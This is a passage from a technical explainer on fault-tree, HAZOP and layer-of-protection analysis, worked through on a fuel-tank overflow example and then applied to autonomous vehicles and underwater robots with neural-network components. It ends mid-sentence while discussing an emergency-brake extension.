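# Fault-tree and hazard-propagation analysis for autonomous vehicles with learned components

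## How process safety traces a deviation to an accident

Hazard-propagation analysis traces how an error or breakdown in one part of a system spreads through other parts until it causes an accident. Fault-tree analysis starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of elementary failures that could produce it. If the probability of each failure is known, an analyst can then calculate the probability of the accident. Engineers developed these methods for missiles, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, which consist largely of pumps, valves, switches and the people who operate them. An autonomous vehicle also contains neural networks trained on examples to recognise pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights. Whether the older methods apply to these networks depends on the methods' assumptions, which are easiest to see in a plant simple enough to calculate by hand.

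In December 2005, a gasoline tank at the Buncefield fuel terminal in England overflowed during filling. The spill formed a vapour cloud that ignited and exploded, and the fire burned for several days. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, analyses a fictitious tank of the same kind. A ship delivers gasoline through a pipeline about 50 times a year, and each fill takes 24 hours. A control-room operator follows the level on an automatic gauge, then closes the tank valve and tells the ship to stop pumping. Three safeguards back up this routine: a high-level alarm that uses the same gauge, a field operator who checks the level separately at set intervals, and an automatic trip that shuts off the flow using its own level switch.

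### The hazard and operability study

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, specialists in a plant's design, operation and maintenance hold a structured meeting to consider everything that could depart from the design. Rausand (2005) advises that the leader should have no responsibility for the process under study. The method came from the British company ICI, and Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) credit it to a 1974 paper by Lawley in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. According to the guide *Hazard & Operability Studies*, the method became more widely used in the chemical industry after an explosion at the Flixborough plant killed 28 people that same year.

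The team divides the plant into nodes, each with one function: the gauge, the transfer line and the tank. It then combines an attribute of the node, such as flow, level or reading, with a fixed set of guide words: no, more, less, early, late, part of, as well as, other than. At the tank, "more level" means more gasoline than the design intended. A deviation is such a departure of a flow, signal or action from the design intent, and it is distinct from its cause. In the same guide's example of a cooling circuit, the deviation is that the water stops circulating, and a failed pump is one possible cause.

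For every deviation that seems credible the team records causes, consequences and safeguards. One chain through the worksheet for the gasoline tank might look like this (safeguards left out):

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | No change in reading | Gauge sticks | Displayed level stays below the true level |
| Control room | Late order to stop | Displayed level too low | Ship goes on pumping |
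| Transfer line | More gasoline delivered | Ship goes on pumping | Tank receives more than it can hold |
| Tank | More level | Tank receives more than it can hold | Gasoline spills and forms a vapour cloud |

The consequence in each row is the cause in the row below, so a stuck gauge leads to an explosion risk several nodes away. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the whole system that can lead to harm. Here the hazard appears only in the last row, although the fault that produced it is in the first.

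Applying other guide words reveals other causes of the same spill. For example, "other than", applied to the destination of the gasoline, identifies the case where an operator has opened the valves to a tank that is already full. Chambers lists five causes in all: the gauge can stick or read low, an operator can route the gasoline to the wrong tank, someone can miscalculate the free space in the tank, the ship can send more than agreed, or the tank's inlet valve can fail open.

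A HAZOP worksheet tends to scatter these routes over many lines. Chambers, who reviewed such studies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive for about 20 years, reports that in many of them the analyst carried only one line into the risk calculation and left out the other causes of the same accident. The worksheet also contains no probabilities and is poorly suited to working out which safeguards must fail together, so engineers draw a fault tree for that.

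### The fault tree

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out fault-tree analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) still called it the leading technical source on the method. The analyst begins with a top event, the one system failure that the tree explains. Three trees covered the whole Minuteman missile, for example, and one of them was for an inadvertent launch. The analyst places the immediate causes of the top event below it, then the immediate causes of each of those, and continues down to basic events, which are elementary failures that need no further explanation and for which the analyst has data. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the event above them, while an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough.

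Fault-tree analysts trace each event to its immediate causes because skipping a step can hide an important fault. Vesely and colleagues gave students a classroom exercise about a pump that can burst a pressure tank, and the most common mistake was to jump from the burst tank straight to the pressure switch. Students who did this missed a relay whose failure alone bursts the tank. In the worked solution, that relay accounts for 86% of the probability of a rupture.

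For the gasoline tank, the top event is "tank overflows during a fill". It has an AND gate beneath it because it requires four things at once: too much gasoline arrives, the alarm does not lead anyone to stop it, the field operator's check does not stop it, and the trip does not stop it. Under "too much gasoline arrives", an OR gate joins the five routes. "The alarm does not lead anyone to stop it" also needs an OR gate, because any of four failures can cause it: the alarm fails, the operator's response fails, a stuck gauge keeps the alarm from sounding, or the inlet valve will not close when the operator tries to shut it.

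Chambers gives equipment failures as rates per year and human errors as probabilities per task. The gauge, for instance, fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, and a fill occupies 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, which makes 0.000274 per fill. Converted in this way, the basic events are:

| Symbol | Basic event | Probability per fill |
|---|---|---|
| G | Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.000274 |
| V | Inlet valve fails open | 0.0000548 |
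| W | Operator lines up the wrong tank | 0.005 |
| U | Someone miscalculates the free space | 0.005 |
| S | Ship sends too much | 0.005 |
| A | Alarm, or the response to it, fails | 0.1 |
| C | Field operator's check fails | 0.1 |
| T | Automatic trip fails | 0.1 |

These figures are typical of those in the studies that companies submitted for review. Chambers warns against using them for any real tank, but they are good enough to show the arithmetic.

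Two formulas do the work. If the inputs to a gate are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another, then

- AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is one minus the probability that none of the inputs occurs. For the three human errors W, U and S, it gives 1 − 0.995³ = 0.0149. Analysts usually just add the probabilities, which gives 0.0150. Vesely and colleagues call this the rare-event approximation. It overestimates the true value, but only by up to about ten percent when each probability is below 0.1.

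It is tempting to apply the formulas gate by gate from the bottom of the tree to the top. In this tree that gives the wrong answer, because G and V each sit under two gates, and the two gates are therefore not independent of each other. The remedy is to write the tree as an equation, with + for "or" and · for "and", and to simplify it before putting in any numbers:

Top = (G + V + W + U + S) · (A + G + V) · C · T

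If the gauge sticks, both brackets are satisfied at once, and whether the alarm would otherwise have worked no longer matters. The same goes for the valve. The equation therefore shrinks to

Top = (G + V + W·A + U·A + S·A) · C · T

Multiplying this expression out gives five terms. Each is a minimal cut set, which means its basic events are together enough to cause the top event, an overflow, but are no longer enough if any one is removed.

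| Minimal cut set | Probability per fill | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| G · C · T | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 15% |
| V · C · T | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3% |
| W · A · C · T | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 27% |
| U · A · C · T | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 27% |
| S · A · C · T | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 27% |
| Sum | 18.3 × 10⁻⁶ | |

The exact value, without the rare-event approximation, is 18.2 × 10⁻⁶. Gate-by-gate multiplication would have given 15.3 × 10⁻⁶, about a sixth too low. With 50 fills a year, the tank overflows about 9 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 1,100 years.

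A stuck gauge is about 18 times rarer than a wrong line-up, yet it contributes more than half as much to the risk because it both starts the accident and disables one of the safeguards. An engineer could reduce this risk by giving the alarm its own sensor. A stuck gauge would then lead to an overflow only if a fourth failure also occurred, and its share of the risk would drop to a tenth of what it is now.

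### Event trees and layers of protection

An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts from one initiating event and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works or fails. Here the initiating event is a wrong line-up, which occurs 0.25 times a year. The alarm catches nine in ten, leaving 0.025 a year. The field operator's check reduces this to 0.0025, and the trip reduces it to 0.00025 overflows a year. An overflow leads to an explosion only if the weather is calm enough for a vapour cloud to build up (probability 0.03, according to Chambers) and ignition is delayed (probability 0.8). The worst branch, an explosion, therefore has a frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The other branches end in a fill that was stopped in time or a spill without an explosion.

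Layer-of-protection analysis keeps only that worst branch. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, developed it in the 1990s with Dow and other companies, and published the standard book on it in 2001. Each initiating event gets a row, and the analyst multiplies its frequency by the failure probability of every layer that could stop it. Chambers's five rows add up to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ explosions per year. The target for an accident that could kill people outside the site is 10⁻⁷, so the tank needs another safeguard that fails no more than 0.46% of the times it is needed. If the analyst had looked only at the worst row, a failure probability of 1.67% would have seemed good enough. Adding the rows therefore raises the new safeguard's required class in the international standard for such equipment from safety integrity level 1 to level 2. Chambers notes that this addition is the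 same operation as an OR gate in a fault tree.

Multiplying along a row is valid only if each layer meets strict conditions. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), the guidance that British regulators and industry drew up after Buncefield, accepts a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, is independent of the initiating event and of every other layer, and can be tested and audited. Two layers that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one. Chambers's table therefore gives the alarm a failure probability of 1, and so no credit, in the rows for the stuck gauge and the failed valve. The guidance also allows a more lenient reading that requires only "sufficient" independence, but the analyst then has to justify it in detail, typically with a fault tree.

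The layers in Chambers's own example are arguably not independent, as the rule requires. A field operator who finds the level too high stops the transfer by setting off the automatic trip, which is also the third layer. If the shut-off that both rely on has jammed, both fail. If half of the trip's failures arose in the shut-off, the two layers would fail together about 5 times in 100, whereas multiplying their failure probabilities gives 1 in 100. This dependence doesn't appear in the table, only in the description of what the operator does.

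### From the tank to the vehicle

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. A physical system with at least one learned component in it is a learning-enabled system. For a vehicle it helps to separate three levels. The model level comprises the trained network and its outputs. The software level comprises the programs that use those outputs, above all tracking, which links detections of the same object over time, and planning, which decides how the vehicle should move. The vehicle level is the motion of the vehicle among other road users. (Qi and colleagues also work with three levels but draw the lines elsewhere: one for the system as a whole, one for the process of developing the network and one for its internal layers.)

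A chain through these levels resembles the worksheet for the tank. A pedestrian steps into the road at dusk, and the network fails to detect them for a series of camera frames. Failing to report an object that is present is a false negative, and in HAZOP terms the deviation is "no detection". The tracking program receives no data to continue the pedestrian's track and drops it ("no track"). The planning program then treats the road ahead as free and sends no command to the brakes ("no braking"). At the vehicle level, the hazard is that the car approaches a person without slowing down, which ends in a collision unless the pedestrian jumps aside or another safeguard prevents it.

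The same chain can form one branch of a fault tree whose top event is the collision. In *Risk and Planning for Mistakes II*, a lecture from a university course on machine learning in production, Kang asks students to build a similar tree for a lane-keeping assistant. Its top event is the vehicle failing to stay in its lane. The causes are violations of requirements, such as that the lane detector identifies the markings correctly, or of assumptions about the environment, such as that the sensors deliver accurate information. Students must find the minimal cut sets and, though they don't have to compute a probability, explain why software makes it especially hard to compute.

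### What the calculation assumes

Part of the answer lies in four assumptions behind the tank's 18 × 10⁻⁶, all of them reasonable for a tank, at least roughly.

Fault-tree analysis assumes that basic events are independent. The three factors of 0.1 for the alarm, the check and the trip can be multiplied only if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the others fail. The probability that A and B both occur is P(A) × P(B given A), and a shared cause, such as a technician who has miscalibrated every sensor on the site, can make P(B given A) much higher than P(B). Kang considers independence a reasonable assumption for mechanical and electronic hardware but difficult to achieve for software, even when different teams write it. In the lecture, Kang leaves the case of learned components as a question for the class.

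Once an analyst draws a fault tree, its causal structure is fixed. The gauge always feeds the alarm, and the same combinations of faults always lead to an overflow. Vesely and colleagues recognized the limits of this. They consider an aircraft that has lost one of its four engines a new system, with different landing characteristics. Similarly, when a first failure brings in a standby unit, the analyst has to define the second failure for the system as it then stands. They also point out that a tree contains only the faults its author found credible.

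Analysts treat each component, such as a valve, as either working or failed. Vesely and colleagues concede that a valve which opens partway is hard to model, and they prefer to reason about complete failures because these are easy to define. A pedestrian detector's failures are rarely so easy to define. It may report a person half a metre from their true position, or with a confidence just below the threshold at which the tracking program uses the detection, and someone has to decide which of these outputs count as failures.

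Process safety usually treats a component's failure rate λ as constant, so the probability that it fails within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when that number is small. A safeguard that sits idle and is tested at intervals T is then out of order for a fraction λT/2 of the time on average. For example, a level switch that fails once in 100,000 hours and is tested once a year would be out of order 4.4% of the time. Vesely and colleagues note that the model ignores early defects and wear, and they recommend it for results to the nearest power of ten. A pedestrian detector's miss rate, by contrast, depends on light, rain, distance and the pedestrian's clothing, so a single figure holds only for the mix of conditions in which it was measured, and only until the detector is retrained.

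## Extending HAZOP to training data and neural networks

A HAZOP team at a fuel terminal can examine each node in the drawing and ask what "more flow" would mean there. A neural network has fewer parts that the team can examine this way, and much of its behaviour depends on how people collected and labelled images months before the vehicle moved. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) concluded that HAZOP did not seem applicable to vehicles without changes, because the standard set contains no guide words for an automated vehicle's tasks. In 2022, Qi and colleagues proposed such changes for learning-enabled systems in a method called HILLS ("Hierarchical HAZOP-Like").

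They developed it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it. The vehicle belongs to the University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* project, which Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded from 2020 to 2022. A camera sends images to YOLO, a widely used type of neural network that detects and locates objects, and a path planner uses the output. A car avoiding pedestrians goes through much the same steps.

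### Levels, nodes and latent hazards

HILLS divides the analysis into three levels and runs a separate HAZOP on each. At the system level, the nodes are the user, the hardware and the transmission of data between parts. At the ML-lifecycle level, the nodes are the steps in developing and deploying the network, which are data collection, labelling, data preprocessing, the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which developers fix before training) and deployment. At the inner-ML level, each layer is a node if the network has no more than five layers. For a larger network such as YOLO, the team groups layers by function, for example feature extraction, and treats each group as a node.

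Qi and colleagues place the localisation node at the lifecycle level, alongside labelling. This is odd because the vehicle performs localisation during the mission, whereas labelling ends before the mission begins. The causes they list for localisation failure include a broken sensor, which is unrelated to the network's training.

A team works through the levels from the top and may stop before looking inside the network if it has found and dealt with every hazard at the higher levels. The rationale is that problems are easier to mitigate there. Judging by the inner-ML rows, a team that stops early would often miss little. In one row, the cause of wrong outputs is a network with too few layers, and the remedy is more layers. In another, too high a learning rate can leave units stuck at an output of zero, and the remedy is a suitable learning rate. A competent developer would do both anyway,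 and neither row describes what the vehicle would do.

Qi and colleagues call a deviation at the lifecycle or inner-ML level a latent hazard because it can lead to an accident only through something at the system level. They record a deviation as a "threat" instead if an attacker is behind it. A wrong label, for example, can stay in a dataset for years and cannot injure anyone by itself. An analyst who has written "low prediction accuracy" in the worksheet has therefore not yet identified a hazard, and still has to explain how the low accuracy affects the vehicle's motion.

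### Guide words for data

HILLS redefines three of the original HAZOP guide words and introduces five new ones. The table takes the meanings from Qi and colleagues and adds examples for a car's pedestrian detector.

| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Part of (redefined) | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | The definition of "pedestrian" omits wheelchair users |
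| Less (redefined) | Too small an amount of data | Only a few hundred night-time images |
| More (redefined) | Too large an amount of data | Near-identical motorway frames swamp the rest |
| Wrong (new) | Wrong setting or data value | A pedestrian labelled as a post |
| Invalid (new) | Invalid value or data flow, possibly in conflict with other components | Image coordinates in a format the tracker cannot read |
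| Incomplete (new) | Incomplete data value | A label without the object's position |
| Perturbed (new) | An external attacker has altered the data | Poisoned training images |
| Incapable (new) | Nobody can label part of the data | A figure too blurred to identify |

The guide words "less" and "more" carry over poorly from process plants to datasets. If a million images include no pedestrians at dusk, the problem is the dataset's composition, not its size, and "part of" is the closest guide word. The guide words also overlap, so two teams would often record the same problem under different names, one as "part of" and the other as "incomplete". Qi and colleagues do not keep strictly to their own list either. Their published worksheets include an "imprecise" extraction of features, but no row uses "less", "more", "invalid" or "incomplete" as its guide word. The choice of guide word matters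 because HILLS later relies on it to connect the levels.

### From a wrong label to an erratic trajectory

The obvious chain in the underwater study runs from a wrong label to low accuracy, then to a misclassified object, and then to an erratic trajectory, though Qi and colleagues state only some of these links. They use "erratic trajectory" to mean that the robot moves into an unsafe area.

| Link | Where it appears |
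|---|---|
| Labelling mistake → wrong label → low prediction accuracy | A row of the lifecycle worksheet |
| Low prediction accuracy → misclassification | No row; the reader has to supply it |
| Misclassification → crash, or failure to turn away from an obstacle | The running text, as a possible cause |
| Misclassification → erratic trajectory | No row; the published causes are missing or corrupted sensor data |

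*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes a HAZOP worksheet row that traces misclassification to erratic navigation, then to unsafe distance to underwater structures, and finally to collision.

The step from low accuracy to misclassification is harder, although it looks trivial, because accuracy is a proportion over many images and a misclassification is an error on one. Two networks could each classify 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, with one spreading its 50 errors over everything the vehicle might see and the other making all 50 on images of the docking cage. Only the second would be useless for docking. Qi and colleagues seem to have had this in mind, because they recommend, as one mitigation, keeping the classifier's reliability *for critical objects* above a value X, though they do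 not say what X should be.

The worksheet also does not specify how many wrong labels would affect the network, and its term "wrong label" covers both isolated and systematic errors. A few wrong labels among a hundred thousand may make no measurable difference, whereas systematically mislabeling one kind of object could teach the network to make that mistake every time.

### Where shared causes sit

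The model, software and vehicle levels all exist at the same time on a moving car. HILLS combines the software and the vehicle's motion in its system level, and its inner-ML level roughly corresponds to the model level. Its lifecycle level has no counterpart among the three. It comes before all of them in time, which is its most useful feature for a fault tree.

Suppose annotators are told not to label pedestrians who are more than half hidden by parked cars. A camera network trained on these labels will tend to miss such pedestrians, and so will a network for the car's lidar, or laser scanner, if its developers transferred the labels from the images to the scans. A fault tree drawn from the running car would show "camera network misses pedestrian" and "lidar network misses pedestrian" as two basic events under an AND gate, and the analyst would multiply their probabilities as if they were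 independent. But the labeling instruction, a single row in the lifecycle worksheet, belongs beneath both events, just as the stuck gauge belonged beneath two gates in the gasoline tank tree.

The underwater study has a single network and doesn't develop the point, but a later study does. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) applies the methods of the tank example to a small self-driving flatbed that carries parts around a factory. In the fault tree for a collision, the basic event "insufficient or biased training data" appears in two separate branches.

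Chambers also carries out a layer-of-protection analysis. The initiating event is a navigation error caused by gradual changes in the factory from what the network learned, and Chambers assumes it happens 0.1 times a year. Four layers could prevent a collision: software that detects anomalies (failure probability 0.1), an operator who can take over remotely (0.1), a second collision-avoidance system that uses lidar (0.01) and a hard-wired emergency stop that an operator has to press (0.1). Multiplying the initiating frequency by the four failure probabilities gives 10⁻⁶ collisions a year, below the target of 10⁻⁵.

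Chambers notes that the anomaly detector and the main network could share a common failure if they learned from similar data, yet still gives the detector full credit. Under the strict rule in the British guidance on fuel storage, it would get no credit, and the estimate would rise to 10⁻⁵ a year, leaving no safety margin. If the remote override and the emergency stop also depend on the same operator, they count as one layer, and the estimate rises to 10⁻⁴, ten times the target. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the estimate can depend on a remark in the adjacent column. Chambers concludes that analysts cannot assume independence between protection layers in such a system.

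### Testing the linking rule

Qi and colleagues connect their levels mainly through the guide words, whereas the tank worksheet connected its nodes through causes and consequences. If the same guide word occurs at two levels, the deviation at the higher level may be the main reason for the latent hazard at the lower one. They extend this to words with similar meanings ("invalid" and "incompatible") and to pairs in which one word includes the other ("no" and "part of").

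Their example pairs "no action" at the system level with "no localisation" at the lifecycle level, and they recommend only that the team consider whether the two are causally related. The shared word "no" fits at least three explanations equally well. If "no action" means that no image travels from the camera to the network, it would cause the loss of localisation. If it means that the vehicle does nothing, as their text elsewhere implies, the loss of localisation could have caused the inaction. It is also possible that neither causes the other. The worksheets attribute "no action" to missing sensor data and "no localisation" to a sensor breakdown, so one dead camera might explain both.

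The rule does worse on the chain from the wrong label. The published rows for an erratic trajectory use "no" and "part of", so "wrong label" matches none of them. It does match "wrong value" at the system level, but the hazard in those rows is a loss of communication due to hardware breakdown or conflicting information. The rule therefore misses a plausible link and instead connects a mislabelled photograph to a loss of communication. It would have found the right link with the row that Dong and colleagues print, where "wrong value" leads from misclassification to erratic navigation, so its success in this case depends on which word was chosen for the row.

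Across the published worksheets, the guide word "wrong" produces seven pairs of deviations at different levels. The cause column confirms one pair, in which a wrong hyperparameter setting leads to wrong feature extraction. An analyst could have found that link without the rule by checking whether the latent hazard in one row appears among the causes in another.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective and that their rule covers only the ideal case in which experts have used identical words. But even identical words are not enough, as the communication example shows. Guide words describe how something departs from the design, and a cause may not depart from it in the same way as its effect. At the gasoline tank, for example, "no change" in the gauge reading led to "more level".

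The paper is also unclear about the direction of causation. When Qi and colleagues introduce the levels, they trace system-level hazards back to the lifecycle level, so causes run upwards. In their linking rule, the higher level supplies the reason for a latent hazard at the lower one. Causes can run in both directions in a working vehicle, because the camera feeds the network and the network feeds the planner, and the camera and planner both belong to the system level. The direction in each case depends on the flow of data and the order of events, so a fault during a dive cannot have caused a labelling error made the year before, even if the two share guide words.

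To estimate probabilities, Qi and colleagues sketch a Bayesian network, a graph in which each event's probability depends on the events leading into it. The sketch connects a few security threats, causes and mitigations at the lifecycle and inner-ML levels. It omits the system level because they find the concepts there too abstract to turn into variables, so it could not yield the probability of an erratic trajectory. They describe the network's numbers as illustrative and leave the use of such networks in practice as an open challenge.

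### From the worksheet to a requirement on the classifier

Dong and colleagues used a more conventional method to get from HAZOP to probabilities. Their simulated underwater vehicle surveys and inspects objects such as pipes and gas tanks, then docks by itself. They began with four properties that a successful mission requires: the vehicle misses no key asset, collides with nothing, keeps a safe distance from each asset and docks reliably. They then used HAZOP to identify the causes and consequences of deviations from these properties, along with mitigations. If a mitigation introduced a new property, they planned to repeat the HAZOP with that property included.

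A HAZOP row can list several causes and several consequences, so it does not convert directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues add a step they call hazard scenario modelling, in which the analyst writes out the chain of intermediate events between one cause and one consequence. In their example, the vehicle misclassifies an asset and, after three intermediate events, fails to keep a safe distance from it. The chain becomes one path in a fault tree, with the misclassification as a basic event and the loss of distance as the top event. Logic gates join this path to the others. Hazard scenario modelling serves the purpose intended for the matching guide words in HILLS, and it requires the analyst to state every link.

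The analyst can then use the tree in reverse, setting a tolerable probability for the top event and trying different probabilities for the basic events until a practical combination meets that target. The probability assigned to misclassification becomes the requirement on the classifier. If the network does not meet it, its developers retrain and reassess it.

Dong and colleagues express this requirement as the probability of misclassification per random input:

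λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies image x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x being the next image in operation. Suppose 90% of images come from clear water, where the network errs 1% of the time, and 10% from murky water, where it errs 20% of the time. Then λ is 0.009 + 0.020 = 0.029. If the water were murky half the time, λ would rise to 0.105 with the same network.

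Dong and colleagues do not give a number for the requirement because they have no tolerable probability for the top event. They would like to base one on the record of human divers and remote operators who do the same work, but they lack the data. In the project workshop slides *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, Zhao (2021) lists the tolerable probability as "missing now" and suggests that regulators or standards may eventually provide it. To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose the vehicle is allowed to lose its safe distance in one encounter out of 100,000, and an independent acoustic guidance system fails to correct one misclassification in 100. The classifier can then misclassify at most one asset in 1,000, provided that no other path in the tree contributes.

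Dong and colleagues also cover only classification, and leave localisation, the timing of detections and tracking for later. Their printed worksheet has blank rows for "too late" and "no value", although a car's failure to detect a pedestrian belongs under "no value".

### Applications in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have adopted the idea of analysing how a network is developed more readily than they have adopted the guide words of HILLS. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) examines the same lifecycle stages and network layers through control loops, using automatic emergency braking as its case. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part or step can fail and the effects of each failure. It also notes that ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, describes a need to analyse the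 off-line training process, which gives carmakers a reason to care about such analysis.

For the factory vehicle, Chambers introduces guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence", "drift" and "bias amplification". These will help a process engineer think of problems that "more" and "less" would not suggest. But they name known problems more than they prompt people to find new ones. "More" can be applied to flow, level or pressure, and sometimes produces a deviation nobody had thought of. "Overconfidence" fits little besides a model's confidence, so it leads the team to what they already knew to look for. The rows are also very compressed. One goes from insufficient diversity in the training data to biased detection of dark-coloured objects, and then to a failure to detect people, without mentioning tracking or planning. The students who jumped from the burst tank to the pressure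 switch missed a relay in the same way.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from five known weaknesses of neural networks in road vehicles instead of guide words: poor generalisation to new conditions, heavy demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The paper names a vehicle hazard for each weakness and rates it by the car industry's usual criteria: the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it. For instance, poor generalisation leads to undetected objects and a collision, and the corresponding safety goal is reliable detection in unfamiliar scenes.

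The concept of a latent hazard would have helped Pavlitska and colleagues. They rate lack of explainability in the same table as collisions, although they admit that it is not directly hazardous but hides other failures from the people who could fix them. They also exclude the training pipeline from the assets they examine for attacks because, they argue, the five weaknesses do not affect it directly. Yet one of the threats they rate as high-risk is an attacker who uploads manipulated images to the training data.

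Timing gets little attention in the published HILLS worksheets, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) suggests that this is a serious omission. In it, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues analysed a two-armed robot that holds up patients with reduced upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. They used SHARD, a HAZOP derivative for computer systems whose five guide words are omission, commission (the system acts when it should not), early, late and value. They redefined these for the services a robot performs, and combined SHARD with an analysis of unsafe control actions. Many of the hazards they found arose without any component failing, from premature actions, mismatched timing, and people or software misreading the system's state. The same guide words suit a pedestrian detector. Most accuracy figures count a correct detection as a success even if it arrives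 half a second late, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled another seven metres.

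## Describing how each component passes on or blocks a failure

HILLS links two deviations when they share a guide word, even if no data passes between the places where they occur. An older family of methods uses the connections between components instead. For each component, the analyst lists the ways its output can go wrong and the internal faults and bad inputs that would cause each one. A program then follows the connections to assemble the fault tree. The words describing a failure must still match across each connection, so an omission at the detector's output must arrive as an omission at the tracker's input. This match is safe because both words describe the same signal at the two ends of one connection.

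A component can pass on, transform, block or create a failure, and a tracking program might do all four. It passes on an omission when it receives no detections and so produces no track. It transforms lateness into omission when it discards detections that arrive too late. It blocks a false object by waiting for several detections before it starts a track. It creates a failure when a bug makes it drop a good track even though its input was correct.

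### Three notations

In *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues trace the idea to the Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation of the 1990s. An analyst using it draws a module for each component, notes which failures the module generates or propagates, and connects the modules into subsystems. Because the drawing is separate from the engineers' design model, it easily goes out of date when the design changes. A successor, the Fault Propagation and Transformation Calculus, attaches each component's failure rules to the design model. The analyst injects a failure and follows its effects to the output. This suits questions about a given failure, such as what happens if the camera goes dark, but it is slow for finding dangerous combinations because a system with 100 possible failures has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to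 try.

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies), the tool that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed, works backwards from the system failure, as a fault-tree analyst does. Each rule names a class of failure and the port, or connection point, where it appears. For example,

O-out1 = O-in1 OR internalFailure

means that output 1 is missing if input 1 is missing or the component itself has failed. A component designed to go silent when it receives bad data has a rule such as O-out = V-in OR C-in, where V is a wrong value and C is commission, a signal that arrives when there should be none.

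The program begins with a failure at the system's output and looks up its rule. It replaces each input failure in that rule with the rule of the component upstream, and repeats this until only internal failures remain. Then it reduces the result to minimal cut sets. Analysts can keep the rules in a library, so they describe each type of valve only once. The calculation is fast enough that the program can also compare thousands of alternative designs to look for those with the best reliability at a given cost.

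Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel (2004), in *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees*, gave each component its own small fault tree, with input and output ports that connect it to its neighbours. These component fault trees are most helpful where components share a cause of failure. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis*, by Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, reproduces an example in which a controller has two processors and one power supply. The supply fails with probability 0.02, each processor fails by itself with probability 0.3, and the controller stops only if both processors are out. The analyst draws the supply once, with a line to each processor, and the controller's failure probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3² = 0.108.

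Multiplying probabilities gate by gate, which was wrong for the gasoline tank, would give 0.099. The relative error grows as the parts become more reliable. If the supply and each processor failed with probability 0.001, this method would give 0.000004 instead of the correct 0.001.

Component fault trees can also hold several top events in one model, such as "no braking" and "braking for no reason". Otherwise, the choice of notation has little effect on the logic. Jahanian and colleagues applied HiP-HOPS and component fault trees to a system that shuts off the gas to a power-station boiler when the water runs low, and obtained the same minimal cut sets from both. They calculated the probability that the system fails to respond as 0.00188 with HiP-HOPS and 0.0010 with the component fault tree, and attribute the difference mainly to how the two programs approximate the effect of shared events.

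### Rules for a car that should brake

The table below applies the method to a car with a pedestrian in its path. Each cell lists what would cause a given failure at a component's output. Italics mark failures that begin inside the component.

| Component | Omission (O) | Wrong value (V) | Late (L) | False object (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | *miss* | *misplace* | *lag* | *ghost* |
| Tracker | O-detector, L-detector or *drop* | V-detector or *mispredict* | None, because it discards late detections | F-detector and *no check* |
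| Planner | O-tracker, V-tracker or *ignore* | *underbrake* | *stall* | F-tracker |
| Brake controller | O-planner or *jam* | V-planner | L-planner | F-planner |

For the planner and the brake controller, the last column means braking for an object that isn't there. The top event "no braking" is an omission at the brake controller. With + for "or", as in the gasoline tank example, the substitution runs as follows:

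No braking = O-planner + jam

= O-tracker + V-tracker + ignore + jam

= O-detector + L-detector + drop + V-detector + mispredict + ignore + jam

= miss + lag + drop + misplace + mispredict + ignore + jam

Each of the seven minimal cut sets contains a single event, so any one of these failures is enough to stop the car from braking. Three of them (*lag*, *misplace* and *mispredict*) begin as something other than an omission, so an analyst who looked only for missing signals would overlook them. False objects lead instead to unneeded braking, which requires both *ghost* and *no check*.

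The planner's rule for wrong values is too crude. A pedestrian reported half a metre from their true position is usually still in the car's path, so the planner would brake. The rule holds only when the error puts the pedestrian's reported position or predicted path outside the car's path. HiP-HOPS lets users define their own failure classes, so an analyst could split "wrong value" into "wrong but still in the path" and "wrong and out of the path". Each such split makes the rules more accurate but also lengthens the table.

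Now suppose the car also has an emergency brake with its own sensor, which does nothing if it misses the pedestrian (*eb-miss*) or if someone has switched it off (*eb-off*). It acts through the same brake controller. The equation becomes

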